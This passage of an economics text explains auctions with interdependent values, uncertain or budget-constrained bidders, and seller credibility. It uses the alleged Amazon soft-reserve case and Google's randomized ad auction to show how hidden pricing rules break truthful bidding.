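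All the proofs of dominance so far assume private values, meaning that a bidder's value would not change if she learned what the other bidders know. Values are interdependent when one bidder's value depends partly on another's information. In the extreme case, a pure common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, as an oil tract would be to companies with identical costs. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, use "common values" for any kind of interdependence, while other authors reserve the term for the extreme case.

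Myerson traced the difference to two kinds of uncertainty. Bidders at a painting sale may not know how much a rival would enjoy the picture, which is uncertainty about preferences, or whether it is an old master or a copy, which is uncertainty about quality. Only uncertainty about quality gives a bidder a reason to change her own value when she learns a rival's. In Myerson's model, bidder i starts with her own estimate tᵢ and would add a correction eⱼ(tⱼ) for each rival j whose estimate tⱼ she learned.

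### No dominant bid for an oil tract

Suppose Ann and Ben bid for a tract in a second-price auction. Ann has surveyed one half and Ben the other. Her survey gives a signal s₁, his gives s₂, and the tract is worth s₁ + s₂ to either of them. Ann's signal is 4, and she doesn't know Ben's.

If Ben bids twice his signal, a price of p means that his signal is p/2 and the tract is worth 4 + p/2. This is more than p when p is below 8, so Ann's best bid is 8. If Ben bids three times his signal, the tract is worth 4 + p/3 at a price of p, and her best bid is 6.

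Ann's bid can be a mistake whether she bids 8 or 6. If Ben triples a signal of 2.2, he bids 6.60, and a bid of 8 wins Ann a tract worth 6.20 for 6.60. If he doubles a signal of 3.5, he bids 7, and with a bid of 6 she misses the chance to buy a tract worth 7.50 for 7.

In the second-price proof, the bidder compares the price with a value she knows. Here the same price can be good or bad, depending on Ben's signal. If his signal can be anything from 0 to 10, the tract is worth between 4 and 14. If Ann bids between these two numbers, she overpays if Ben has a signal of 0 and bids slightly less than she does, and she misses a bargain if he has a signal of 10 and bids slightly more. If she bids 4 or less, she misses a bargain if Ben bids 5 with a signal of 10. If she bids 14 or more, she overpays if he bids 13 with a signal of 0. So no bid is even very weakly dominant.

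Bidding the average value doesn't solve the problem. If Ben's signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, it averages 5, so Ann might estimate the tract at 9 and bid that. If Ben reasons the same way, he bids s₂ + 5. Ann then wins only when his signal is below 4, and she pays s₂ + 5 for a tract worth s₂ + 4, so she loses 1 every time she wins. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning suggests that the other bidders' signals were low.

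Winning can also be good news about a tract's value. *Winner's bliss* considers an oil company and a gas company bidding for the same tract, where evidence of oil raises the tract's value to the oil company and lowers it to the gas company. Suppose a tract is worth twice a company's own signal minus its rival's, and the signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A company with a signal of 0.6 would estimate the value at 0.70. But if the higher signal wins, the rival's signal averages 0.3 when this company wins, so the tract is worth 0.90 on average.

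### Ex post equilibrium

When bidders do not know their values, economists usually replace dominance with ex post equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no bidder would change her bid even after learning everyone's signal, as long as the others keep to their strategies.

Ann and Ben are in an ex post equilibrium if each bids twice their own signal. If Ann's signal is 4 and Ben's is s₂, the tract is worth 4 + s₂ and Ann bids 8. When s₂ is below 4, she wins, pays Ben's bid of 2s₂ and gains 4 − s₂. When s₂ is above 4, she loses, and outbidding Ben would have meant paying 2s₂, which is more than the tract is worth. Ann doesn't need to know how likely each signal is, but she does need Ben to bid twice his signal.

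There are other ex post equilibria. In one, Ben bids three times his signal and Ann bids 1.5 times hers, and each strategy is a best reply to the other. If Ann's signal is 4 and Ben's is 3, Ann wins the tract for 6 in the earlier equilibrium, while Ben wins it for 6 in this one. The auction rules don't determine which equilibrium they play.

The choice between equilibria matters more when the tract is worth more to one bidder than to the other. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that the second-price auction then has infinitely many ex post equilibria in which the bidder to whom the tract is worth less sometimes wins. With private values, an inefficient equilibrium requires someone to make a weakly dominated bid, but many of these equilibria do not.

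With two bidders, repeated reasoning can still rule out these equilibria. Suppose the tract is worth s₁ + s₂/2 to Ann and s₂ + s₁/2 to Ben, and signals can be any number from zero up. Ann's signal is again 4.

1. The tract is worth at least 4 to Ann, so she should not bid less than 4. By the same argument, Ben should not bid less than his own signal.
2. If Ben bids p, his signal is therefore at most p, and the tract is worth at most 4 + p/2 to Ann. This is less than p when p is above 8, so she should not bid more than 8. Likewise, Ben should not bid more than twice his signal.
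3. If Ben bids p, his signal is therefore at least p/2, and the tract is worth at least 4 + p/4 to Ann. She should not bid less than 5.33.
4. The next round lowers her highest reasonable bid to 6.40, and further rounds close in on 6.

When both bid 1.5 times their signals, the bidder with the higher value always wins. Chung and Ely prove that the method works for two bidders whenever each one's signal affects their own value more than the other's. With three or more bidders, in a symmetric model where signals add up, it works only if each bidder's own signal affects their value more than all the others' signals combined. The method fails for the pure common value because, at the second step, the tract could be worth as much as 4 + p, which is always more than p, so no high bid is ruled out.

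This is much more demanding than DSIC, because Ann has to trust Ben to reason correctly, and to trust her to do the same, through many rounds.

### The generalized Vickrey auction

With three bidders, a second-price auction can fail to give the item to the bidder who values it most, however they bid. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, the item is worth s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4 to the first bidder, s₂ + s₁/4 + s₃/2 to the second and s₃ to the third. If the first two bidders' signals, s₁ and s₂, are both 1, the first bidder values the item most when s₃ is slightly below 1, and the second does when s₃ is slightly above 1. Neither knows s₃, so their bids can't depend on it.

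Dasgupta and Maskin therefore let each bidder submit a bid that depends on the item's value to the others. In the example of Ann and Ben, her value is s₁ + s₂/2 and his is s₂ + s₁/2. If Ann's signal is 4 and Ben's value is v₂, his signal must be v₂ − 2. Her value is then 4 + (v₂ − 2)/2, or 3 + v₂/2, and this formula is her truthful bid. If Ben's signal is 2, his truthful bid is 1.5 + v₁/2, where v₁ is Ann's value.

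The seller finds the only pair of values that fits both formulas, which is the true values, 5 for Ann and 4 for Ben, so Ann wins. She pays the lowest fixed bid that would have won. If she had bid a fixed amount p, Ben's formula would have given 1.5 + p/2, which is less than p when p is above 3, so she pays 3.

As in the ordinary Vickrey auction, Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If Ben is truthful, her price is 1.5 times his signal, and her truthful formula wins exactly when the tract is worth more to her than this price. Truthful bidding is therefore an ex post equilibrium, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it is not dominant. If Ben's signal is 0 but he submits the formula for a signal of 3, Ann wins a tract worth 4 and pays 4.50 when she submits her truthful formula.

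The seller does not need to know how signals affect values, but the bidders need some idea. A bidder who has none can submit a fixed number, which works much like an ordinary second-price bid.

The auction is efficient only if a higher signal raises a bidder's own value and, when two bidders tie for the highest value, each one's signal affects their own value more than it affects the other's. Economists call the second requirement the single-crossing condition. With three or more bidders, further technical conditions apply.

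Dasgupta and Maskin use an example with two oil drillers to show why single crossing is necessary. Oil sells for 4 a unit. The first driller has a fixed cost of 1 and pays 2 for each unit she extracts, while the second has a fixed cost of 2 and pays 1 a unit. A tract with s units is therefore worth 2s − 1 to the first and 3s − 2 to the second. Only the first driller has tested the tract. She should drill if it holds between 0.5 and 1 units, and the second driller should drill if it holds more than 1.

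Suppose she finds 2 units. If she reported 0.8, she would get the rights and earn 3 from drilling, so to deter this lie the seller must pay her at least 3 more for reporting 2 than for reporting 0.8. But if she finds 0.8 units, drilling earns her only 0.6, so she would report 2 to collect the larger payment. No payments can make her report truthfully in both cases. The allocation rule is not monotone, because she loses the tract when it becomes more valuable to her.

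Efficiency can also fail when a bidder has two separate pieces of private information. Suppose a driller learns both how much the oil will sell for and her own drilling cost. She values the tract at 6 if these are 10 and 4, and also if they are 8 and 2. A rival with a cost of 3 would value it at 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the rival should win in the first case and the driller in the second. But the driller's own preferences are the same in both cases, so the seller can't rely on her to reveal which one is true. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that no auction is efficient in general when private information has several dimensions.

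Some later truthful auctions guarantee only a constant fraction of the highest possible value. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) cites auctions that do this when signals are submodular, meaning that a rise in one signal matters less when the others are high.

An ascending auction can also reveal the missing information, because a bidder who sees a rival leave can work out the rival's signal and revise her own estimate. *Winner's bliss* proves that an ascending auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium even when good news for one bidder is bad news for the others. The main condition is that raising everyone's signal by the same small amount raises every bidder's value.

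### Bidders who know only a range

A bidder may be unsure of her value even when her rivals have no information that would help her estimate it. If she can assign probabilities to her possible values and cares only about her average gain, she can treat the average of those values as her value, and the second-price proof applies. If instead one expert tells her the item is worth 90 to her, another tells her 110, and she has no basis for weighting the two estimates, she faces what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

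*Knightian Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2011) assumes that a bidder who knows only a range for her value prefers one bid to another only if it is at least as good for every value in that range. She then has no dominant bid in a second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is 100, for example, bidding 95 is better than bidding 105 if her value is 90, but worse if her value is 110.

The seller could ask for the whole range instead of a single number, but this doesn't restore useful dominant strategies. Suppose two possible ranges overlap, such as 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. A bidder whose value is between 1 and 2 might have either range. If reporting one's true range is always best, the two reports must give her the same utility at every value in the overlap. Utility is value times the chance of winning, minus the payment, so it is a straight line in her value. Two straight lines that meet at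 more than one point are identical, so both reports must give the same chance of winning and the same payment.

The same argument links the range 1 to 3 with the range 2 to 4, and so on up to any range. A bidder's report therefore can't affect her own chance of winning. If ten bidders all report 0 to 2, at least one has no more than a 10% chance of winning, and her chance would be no better if her range were 1,000 to 1,002. A seller who insists on dominant strategies can guarantee only about 1/n of the highest value among n bidders, and he could guarantee that much by giving the item to a bidder chosen at random.

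The argument holds only if the possible ranges overlap. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, note that if the possible ranges are far enough apart, a seller can restrict the allowed bids so that no rival bid falls inside a bidder's range. Each bidder then has a dominant bid, and the auction can be fully efficient.

When ranges do overlap, the seller can rely on a weaker assumption, that nobody makes a weakly dominated bid. In a second-price auction, this leaves each bidder with every bid from the bottom to the top of her range. If no range is wider than w, the winner's value is at most 2w below the highest value. The loss can reach 2w when, for example, one bidder's range is 90 to 100 and the other's is 100 to 110. Both may bid 100, and the first may win the tie even though her true value is 90 and the other's is 110. Chiesa and colleagues prove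 that, with n bidders, no auction with a finite number of possible bids can guarantee a loss much smaller than 2w(1 − 1/n).

The 2011 paper measures uncertainty as a percentage. If every bidder knows her value to within a fraction d of the middle of her range, the second-price auction guarantees about ((1 − d)/(1 + d))² of the highest value. No auction without a lottery can guarantee more. The best lottery, whose design depends on d, guarantees

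((1 − d)² + 4d/n) / (1 + d)².

The table compares these guarantees with giving the item away at random.

| Uncertainty d | Bidders | Random gift | Second-price auction | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 10% | 4 | 25% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 11% | 56% |
| 50% | 4 | 25% | 11% | 33% |

With two bidders, the second-price auction guarantees more than giving the item to a random bidder only if d is below about 17%. These are worst-case figures. The 11% figure requires one bidder to overestimate their value as much as possible and the other to underestimate theirs as much as possible.

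The results also depend on how bidders deal with uncertainty. If a bidder judges every outcome by the lowest value in her range, bidding that value is her dominant strategy in a second-price auction. The impossibility result applies to bidders who have no settled way of comparing the possibilities.

### Budgets and required returns

Some bidders know their values but do not simply maximize value minus price. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 but can't pay more than 7. In a second-price auction she should bid 7, the smaller of her value and her budget. She wins at any price below 7 and never owes more than she has. Apart from exact ties, this bid is dominant. *Sequential Auctions with Budget-Constrained Bidders* also treats the budget as an upper limit on the second-price bid.

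The item may now go to someone who values it less, such as a rival with a value of 8 and no budget limit. Che and Gale (1998) found in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* that when bidders face absolute spending limits, a first-price auction earns the seller more on average than a second-price auction and creates more total value. Bidders in a first-price auction bid below their values, so they reach their limits less often.

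Advertisers often require a minimum return on what they spend. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, study a bidder who will pay only if her value v is at least r times the price. She maximizes value minus price within that limit and treats exceeding it as infinitely bad. Her cap is c = v/r, so if v is 10 and r is 2, she will pay at most 5. If she bid 10 in a second-price auction and the highest rival bid were 7, she would win and pay 7, which is above her cap.

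Bidding her cap of 5 is almost always best for the advertiser, but it can fail at a tie. If a rival also bids 5 and wins the tie, she misses a gain of 5 that she would have had by bidding 6. But if the rival bids 5.50, a bid of 6 wins at a price above her cap, which is disastrous for her. Neither bid is therefore dominant. Ties don't matter to an ordinary bidder, because she gains nothing by winning at a price equal to her value. A bidder whose budget is below her value has the same problem as the advertiser.

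Zhuang and colleagues work out which auctions are both DSIC and individually rational when bidders report v and r and the seller knows neither. Without lotteries, each bidder must again face a threshold price set by her rivals' reports, but the outcome now depends on whether her cap exceeds it. She must win if her cap equals the threshold and her value is higher than her cap. The second-price rule fails because two bidders with equal caps can't both win.

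The seller can fix this by adding a small amount σ to each threshold. With σ = 0.01, a bidder facing a rival with a cap of 5 needs a cap of at least 5.01, and pays 5.01 if she wins. If both caps are 5, nobody wins, and neither bidder wants to lie, because she would have to pay more than 5 to win. To raise as much revenue as possible, the seller applies Myerson's optimal auction to caps instead of values and adds σ to its thresholds. As σ shrinks, revenue approaches the most that any truthful auction without lotteries can earn. If no bidder requires a return above 2, that maximum is at least half of what the best truthful auction with lotteries could earn.

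With lotteries, both v and c can affect a bidder's chance of winning, x(v, c). Her payment must be

p(v, c) = v · x(v, c) − ∫₀ᶜ x(z, z) dz − ∫ x(z, c) dz,

where the last integral runs from c to v. The first integral covers bidders whose caps equal their values, and the second raises the value from c to v while holding the cap fixed. When c = v, the second integral disappears and the ordinary payment formula remains.

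Two further conditions must hold: no bidder's payment divided by her chance of winning may exceed her cap, and if a bidder has a higher value than another and could afford the other's payment divided by the other's chance of winning, she must have at least as high a chance of winning. Unlike the ordinary formula, this formula can produce payments that bidders refuse to make even when a bid of zero costs nothing, so the seller has to design the allocation and the payments together.

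A seller can also earn more from a single buyer by offering lotteries than by posting a price, which is impossible in the ordinary model. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is 10 but knows only that her cap is between 5 and 10. A posted price of 7 earns nothing if her cap is 5. Zhuang and colleagues show that the seller should offer some chance of winning for free and charge 10 per unit for any further chance. If the best price for a certain win is 7, the first 30% is free, and a larger chance x costs 10x − 3. A buyer with a cap of 5 then takes a 60% chance for 3.

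A buyer with a cap of 8 can afford the certain win, but her average gain is 3 whether she chooses that or any smaller chance of winning down to 30%. The seller earns 7 from her only if she chooses the certain win, which is the most expensive of these options.

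## Amazon's advertising auctions and the seller's promise to follow the rule

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that the seller follows the rule. With sealed bids, the winner usually cannot check this. She knows what she bid and what she paid, but she never sees the bid that supposedly set the price. If she bids 10 and the highest rival bid is 6, the seller can invent a rival bid of 9.99 and charge her that amount.

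On 31 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it described its advertising auctions as second-price but secretly charged many winners more than the second-price rule allows, up to their full bids. Amazon denies that it misled advertisers, and no court has ruled on the claims.

### What the plaintiffs allege

When someone searches for a product on Amazon, advertisers compete to place ads beside the results. Each names the most it will pay for a click. According to the FTC, Amazon told advertisers for years that a winner would pay "one cent more than the next highest bidder".

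PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, an account of the complaint, describes a two-stage calculation. Amazon first ranks the ads by bid and relevance and works out what the winner would owe under the second-price rule. It then applies a "soft reserve", which can raise the charge up to the winner's bid. In documents the plaintiffs quote, Amazon's head of advertising called the result a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate", and a company scientist wrote of "an invented auction participant". The plaintiffs compare this to shill bidding, in which a seller places false bids to push up the price.

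The alleged change came in 2018 for Sponsored Brands ads and in mid-2019 for Sponsored Products, the largest kind of ad. The table shows how often Sponsored Products advertisers paid exactly what they had bid, according to the plaintiffs.

| Period | Alleged share of clicks charged at the winner's own bid |
|---|---|
| Five weeks in September and October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30–40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
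| Five weeks in October and November 2023 | 52–64% |
| 2024 | 79.1% |

The 2020 and 2023 figures cover only five weeks each, so the apparent dip in 2023 may not hold for the whole year. These shares also don't measure how much anyone overpaid, as Gans (2026) points out in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*. An advertiser who bids $2 and pays $2 has overpaid by about a cent if the next bid was $1.98, and by 99 cents if it was $1. Axios' *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over deceptive advertising practices* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' total of more than $20 billion in revenue from over 1.2 million advertisers.

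An exchange in the complaint shows why the description of the auction matters. In February 2024 an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 when his competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2. He was told that the charge generally depended on the next-highest bid, so a bid of $2 against a bid of $1 would cost $1.01. He wrote back that he had set a $5 bid on every keyword. Under the rule he was given, he would pay about $2 a click, but a high enough soft reserve would make him pay $5.

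### Why a soft reserve makes truthful bidding a mistake

Let b be the winner's bid, m the highest rival bid and s the soft reserve. Leaving aside relevance and the extra cent, the alleged price of a single ad slot is

price = max(m, min(b, s)).

The winner pays the second bid or the smaller of her own bid and the soft reserve, whichever is larger. PPC Land's *Explaining soft reserve* gives the same rule in words. Amazon says that a winner who bids more than the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids less pays her bid. This matches the formula whenever the second bid is below the soft reserve. The two sides therefore largely agree on how the soft reserve works, but they disagree about what Amazon told advertisers and whether it harmed them.

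The next table shows the gain of a bidder with value 10.

| Her bid | Rival bids 6, ordinary second-price rule | Rival bids 6, soft reserve 9 | Rival bids 8.50, soft reserve 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a soft reserve of 9 and a rival bid of 6, a bidder whose value is 10 gains 1 by bidding truthfully and 3 by bidding 7. Because another bid does better than the truthful one, the auction violates the DSIC inequality itself, not only the strictness requirement. The allocation rule is still monotone, since the highest bidder wins, but the payment rule fails. DSIC requires a winner to pay her threshold price, which is 6 here whatever she bids, and the soft reserve makes her payment depend on her bid.

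No other bid is dominant either. Bidding 7 earns more than bidding 10 when the rival bids 6, but it loses a profitable slot when the rival bids 8.50. For a bidder whose value is below the soft reserve, the auction is effectively first-price.

An ordinary reserve of 9 would also charge the truthful bidder 9. But if she bid 7, the ordinary reserve would shut her out, so she would gain nothing by bidding low, while the soft reserve would let her win and pay 7. A seller who uses an ordinary reserve keeps bidders truthful by leaving the slot empty when no bid reaches the reserve.

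For the same reason, an invented bidder does not always undermine the auction. If the seller fixes the false bid in advance and keeps the item when that bid is highest, he has only set a secret reserve price. The false bid does harm when he chooses it after seeing the winning bid.

### Auctions with several slots

A page of search results usually has room for more than one ad. The FTC says that Amazon described its auctions as generalized second-price auctions, the standard format for such ads, and that advertisers understood them that way. In this format, the highest bidder gets the best slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

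This auction is not DSIC even when the seller runs it exactly as announced. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks an hour and the second slot 80. An advertiser values a click at 10, and her two rivals bid 8 and 2. If she bids 10, she gets the top slot at 8 a click and gains 200 an hour. If she bids 5, she gets the second slot at 2 a click and gains 640.

The top slot is too expensive because she pays 8 for all 100 clicks, although she needed to outbid 8 only for the last 20 and could have had the other 80 by outbidding 2. Under the payment formula for DSIC auctions, she would pay 80 · 2 + 20 · 8 = 320 for the top slot, or 3.20 a click. She would gain 680 by bidding truthfully, more than the 640 from the second slot.

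With a single slot, an advertiser has no lower slot to win instead, and the generalized second-price auction becomes the ordinary second-price auction, as van Tartwijk (2026) notes in *Randomizing in Search Ad Auctions to Extract Revenue from Runaway Winners*. Even with several slots, an advertiser who lowers her bid but keeps her position pays the same price under the announced rule. Under a soft reserve she may pay less, which gives her an extra reason to bid below her value.

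Ranking ads by relevance as well as by bid does not create this problem. It works like counting a small firm's bid double. With one slot, truthful bidding is still dominant if the winner pays her threshold price.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon published its defence on the day of the suit. It says that after it began to rely more on relevance, relevant ads won good positions with low bids, at prices below what the positions were worth. It says it introduced soft reserves as an estimate of the positions' market value. It also says that it has told advertisers in its campaign software since 2018 that a bid is the most they could pay, and that "in no scenario" does anyone pay more.

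That last point would be equally true of a first-price auction, where advertisers still do better by shading their bids.

Amazon replies that hardly anyone saw the older training material that described a second-price rule. Three courses that the FTC cites had 1,849 enrolments in all. The plaintiffs' list is longer and includes presentations to large advertisers such as Sony and Samsung between 2020 and 2023.

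Amazon's defence is mostly about results. It says the average price of a click on Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while sales per click improved. It estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone. But PPC Land observes that the plaintiffs instead compare the final charge with the second-price charge that Amazon had already calculated for the same auction. Advertisers could have gained from better ranking and still have paid more than the rule they were told about required.

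Amazon also reports that the average winning bid fell by half over the same period. If the two averages cover the same clicks, the price of a click at least doubled as a share of the winning bid. A growing soft reserve would raise that share, though closer competition between relevant ads could also have contributed.

Amazon's other main argument is that advertisers respond to what they pay and sell rather than to descriptions of the auction. It says 80% of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change, many of them presumably made by software. It also says nobody, including Amazon, can predict the reserves in advance. This would be harmless with an ordinary reserve, but with a soft reserve the best bid depends on what the reserve is.

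Evidence from another platform only partly supports Amazon. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied advertisers on a platform that switched from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers lowered their bids after the switch, but not by enough given the competition each faced. If the plaintiffs quote Amazon's internal documents fairly, the company itself expected the description to matter, predicting in one document a "downward spiral" of lower bids if advertisers learned about the surcharges.

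The case is still at an early stage. In early November 2026 the plaintiffs filed a version of the complaint with fewer passages blacked out. Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reports that, according to the FTC, the new passages concern alleged manipulation of auction results to meet financial targets. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* adds an allegation that Amazon raised some prices by as much as 250% to bring in another $87 million worldwide. The federal claim rests on consumer protection law, so the court must mainly decide whether Amazon deceived its advertisers or treated them unfairly, not whether soft reserves are legal in general.

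### Which auctions a seller can be trusted to run

In 1961, Vickrey warned that a seller could raise the price by slipping in a late bid just below the highest one. He suggested that a trustworthy outsider receive and certify all the bids, then hand them over together. He also advised showing the winner the second-best bid so that she could check her price. The plaintiffs cite his warning, and according to their complaint, Amazon shows advertisers neither the runner-up's bid nor the charge for each click.

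A seller can gain a lot by cheating. Van Tartwijk cites New Zealand's 1990 sale of radio spectrum, which used second-price auctions without reserve prices. One winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Cheating can also be profitable in a typical auction if bidders trust the seller. If two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both bid truthfully, the second-highest bid averages 1/3 and the highest averages 2/3, so a seller who charges winners their own bids doubles his average revenue.

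The seller can't rely on this once bidders suspect him. Rothkopf and Harstad showed in 1995 that bidders who think a seller may insert fictitious bids will lower their own bids. If both bidders in the two-bidder example think there is a one-in-four chance that the winner will have to pay her own bid, in equilibrium they bid only 80% of their values. An honest seller's average revenue then falls from 0.33 to 0.27, so he has good reason to pay for an outside check like Vickrey's.

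Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, gave two main explanations for why sellers seldom used the format. Bidders fear cheating, and they don't want to reveal their values to people they will bargain with later. For example, if a builder wins a contract worth 10 to her at a price of 6, a supplier who learns both numbers knows that she stands to gain 4 and can ask for some of it. Lucking-Reiley's later history of stamp dealers shows that the format was less rare than economists thought, at least among firms that depended on their reputation with regular customers.

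In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked which auctions need no outside check. In their model, the seller deals with each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as what he tells each bidder is consistent with some honest auction, so that no single bidder could tell. An auction is credible if the seller can't profit from breaking the rules in this way.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test because a rival might really have bid 9.99. A first-price auction passes because the winner pays her own bid, so the seller can't overcharge her, and he would lose money by selling to a lower bidder.

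An ascending auction can also give the seller reason to follow the rule, because he doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the seller sets the revenue-maximizing reserve of 10, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 12. If the seller ends the auction there, he earns 12. If he pretends that somebody else is still bidding and lets the price rise to 14, the last bidder stays with probability 3/4. He has no buyer if she leaves, so he earns only 10.50 on average.

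This result depends on the reserve price. Without one, the second-last bidder might leave at 4, and the seller would then gain by pretending that bidder was still in. Raising the price to 10 would earn him 6.25 on average instead of 4.

Akbarpour and Li studied revenue-maximizing auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that the first-price auction is the only credible one that collects sealed bids in a single round, and that the ascending auction is the only credible one in which bidders have a dominant strategy. So a seller who wants both sealed bids and a dominant strategy has to ask bidders to trust him or let somebody else verify the result. An advertising platform can hardly run a public ascending auction for every slot it sells while a page loads.

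### When repeated bidding exposes the surcharge

An advertiser who wins a single auction and is charged her full bid cannot conclude that the platform broke the second-price rule, since a rival may have bid the same amount. But she takes part in thousands of auctions and can change her bid between them. Gans, who has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters, works out when this experience would reveal a soft reserve, and finds that it depends on the reports the platform sends to advertisers. His model assumes the alleged pricing rule and does not judge whether the allegations are true.

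Suppose the reports flag every win where the charge equalled the bid. If rival bids can be any amount, an exact tie almost never happens in an honest second-price auction. An advertiser who rules out ties therefore knows after the first flag that the description is wrong. The flag doesn't disclose any rival's bid.

An advertiser who trusts the description of the auction may never find out that it is wrong if her reports give only her average charge and the share of auctions she wins. Suppose she values a click at 10, bids 10 and pays 9 on average. An auction that followed the described rule would produce the same report if her rivals bid about 9. Gans proves that, for any fixed bid, some pattern of rival bids under that rule would produce the same win rate and expected charge as a soft reserve. Since she believes bidding her value is best, she has no reason to try another bid, and her reports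 remain consistent with that belief.

An advertiser who is unsure of the rule will eventually learn it, but perhaps very slowly. If she thinks a soft reserve is unlikely and sets each bid to maximize her current expected profit, she shades only a little and learns little from such a small change in her bid. The minimum number of auctions she needs before she considers a soft reserve more likely than not is inversely proportional to her initial doubt, so it is ten times as large for 1% doubt as for 10%. Her total expected loss from not knowing the rule stays below a fixed limit if she gets flagged reports, but grows without limit if she gets only averages and rivals sometimes bid more than her value.

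She would learn more from larger experiments. Suppose the soft reserve is 9, and in 100 auctions the highest rival bid is below 7 in 60 and between 7 and 8 in another 10. If she bids 7, she wins 60 times and pays 420. If she bids 8, she wins 70 times and pays 560. The ten extra wins cost her 14 each, because the higher bid also raised the price of the 60 she was already winning. In an honest second-price auction with one slot, an extra win could not have cost more than 8. Gans suggests that a court could look for this pattern in records of what additional wins cost.

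According to the complaint, Amazon reports totals by keyword, and a 2019 planning document called the reporting "highly obfuscated". Automatic bidding tools can change an advertiser's bid without showing her the new one, so she may not know what bid to compare her charge with. The plaintiffs say that Amazon effectively removed a limit on the surcharge in December 2021, and that more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. Some agencies said the pricing looked close to first-price. Amazon's staff prepared a reply that attributed the price rise to holiday shopping. A sudden increase is easier to spot than a gradual one, and the plaintiffs allege that Amazon usually hid its increases by making them in busy seasons.

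If every advertiser understood the rule, the surcharge might earn Amazon nothing. In *Soft Floors in Auctions*, Zeithammer (2019) proved that a soft reserve has no effect on revenue when all bidders' values come from the same distribution. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and know that the soft reserve is 0.3. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value below 0.6 bids half of it, as in a first-price auction, and a bidder with a higher value bids truthfully. The bidder with the higher value still always wins, so by Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem the seller earns 1/3 on average, the same as without the soft reserve. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why the Online Ad World Abandoned Soft-Floor Auctions* reports that online exchanges dropped soft reserves because they were complicated and did not raise revenue.

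The result no longer holds when only some bidders know about the soft reserve. Suppose the soft reserve is above every bid. Ann values a slot at 10, trusts the description and bids 10. Ben values it at 12 but knows about the soft reserve and bids 9. Ann wins and pays 10, so she gains nothing, and the slot goes to the advertiser who values it less. Gans concludes that disclosure would return money to advertisers, but that removing the surcharge would also restore efficiency without requiring truthful bidders to learn anything.

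### Google's randomized auction

Google changed its search auctions in a different way in 2019. Its new rule sometimes swapped the two highest-scoring ads when their scores were close, so the runner-up could win. The plaintiffs in the US antitrust case against Google said that a winner sometimes had to bid 3.7 times as much as the runner-up to avoid a swap. The claims against Amazon have not led to a ruling, but in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google was a monopolist and cited its control over auction prices, including this rule, as direct evidence.

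A rule of this kind can be DSIC with the right payments, and van Tartwijk analyses such a version for a single slot. The highest bidder wins for certain if her lead is large enough. Otherwise, she and the bidders with bids close to hers have equal chances in a lottery. Suppose a bidder has one rival, who bids 4, and a bid must be more than twice the other to win for certain. The bidder then loses if she bids below 2, has a half chance of winning between 2 and 8, and wins for certain above 8. Under the payment formula, she pays on average 2 · ½ = 1 for the half chance and 2 · ½ + 8 · ½ = 5 for the certain win.

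With a value of 10, she gains 5 by bidding truthfully and only 4 by bidding 7. She pays the seller 5, compared with 4 in a second-price auction, to avoid the lottery. But if her value is 6, both bidders enter the lottery, and the seller receives only 2.50 on average.

The rule therefore raises revenue when most advertisers are a poor match for a search and a few are a very good one, so the winner is often far ahead. An ordinary reserve can also raise the price for such a winner, but it may exclude the weaker advertisers altogether. Van Tartwijk finds that randomizing can then increase total value as well as revenue, although it still taxes the best-matched advertisers and sometimes shows users a less relevant ad. Google's expert at the trial defended the rule as a way to show a wider variety of ads.

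Van Tartwijk's version is truthful because bidders know the payment rule and the seller follows it. The exact rule Google used is still unclear, and one internal document read, "We don't want to have to say we randomize". In his model, advertisers can't work out both their rivals' values and the pricing rule from their own results. An advertiser who loses with a bid of 7 doesn't know whether a rival bid more or she lost the lottery. According to PPC Land, the court in the Google case has since ordered the company to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

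## Several items and public decisions

The usual auction for several ad slots, the generalized second-price auction, is not DSIC, but another extension of the second-price rule is. With one item, the winner pays the highest rival bid. This equals the loss her presence causes the others, because without her the runner-up would have won the item, which is worth that much to him. If every participant pays the loss her presence causes the others, truthful reporting stays dominant with any number of items, and also in public decisions where nothing is for sale.

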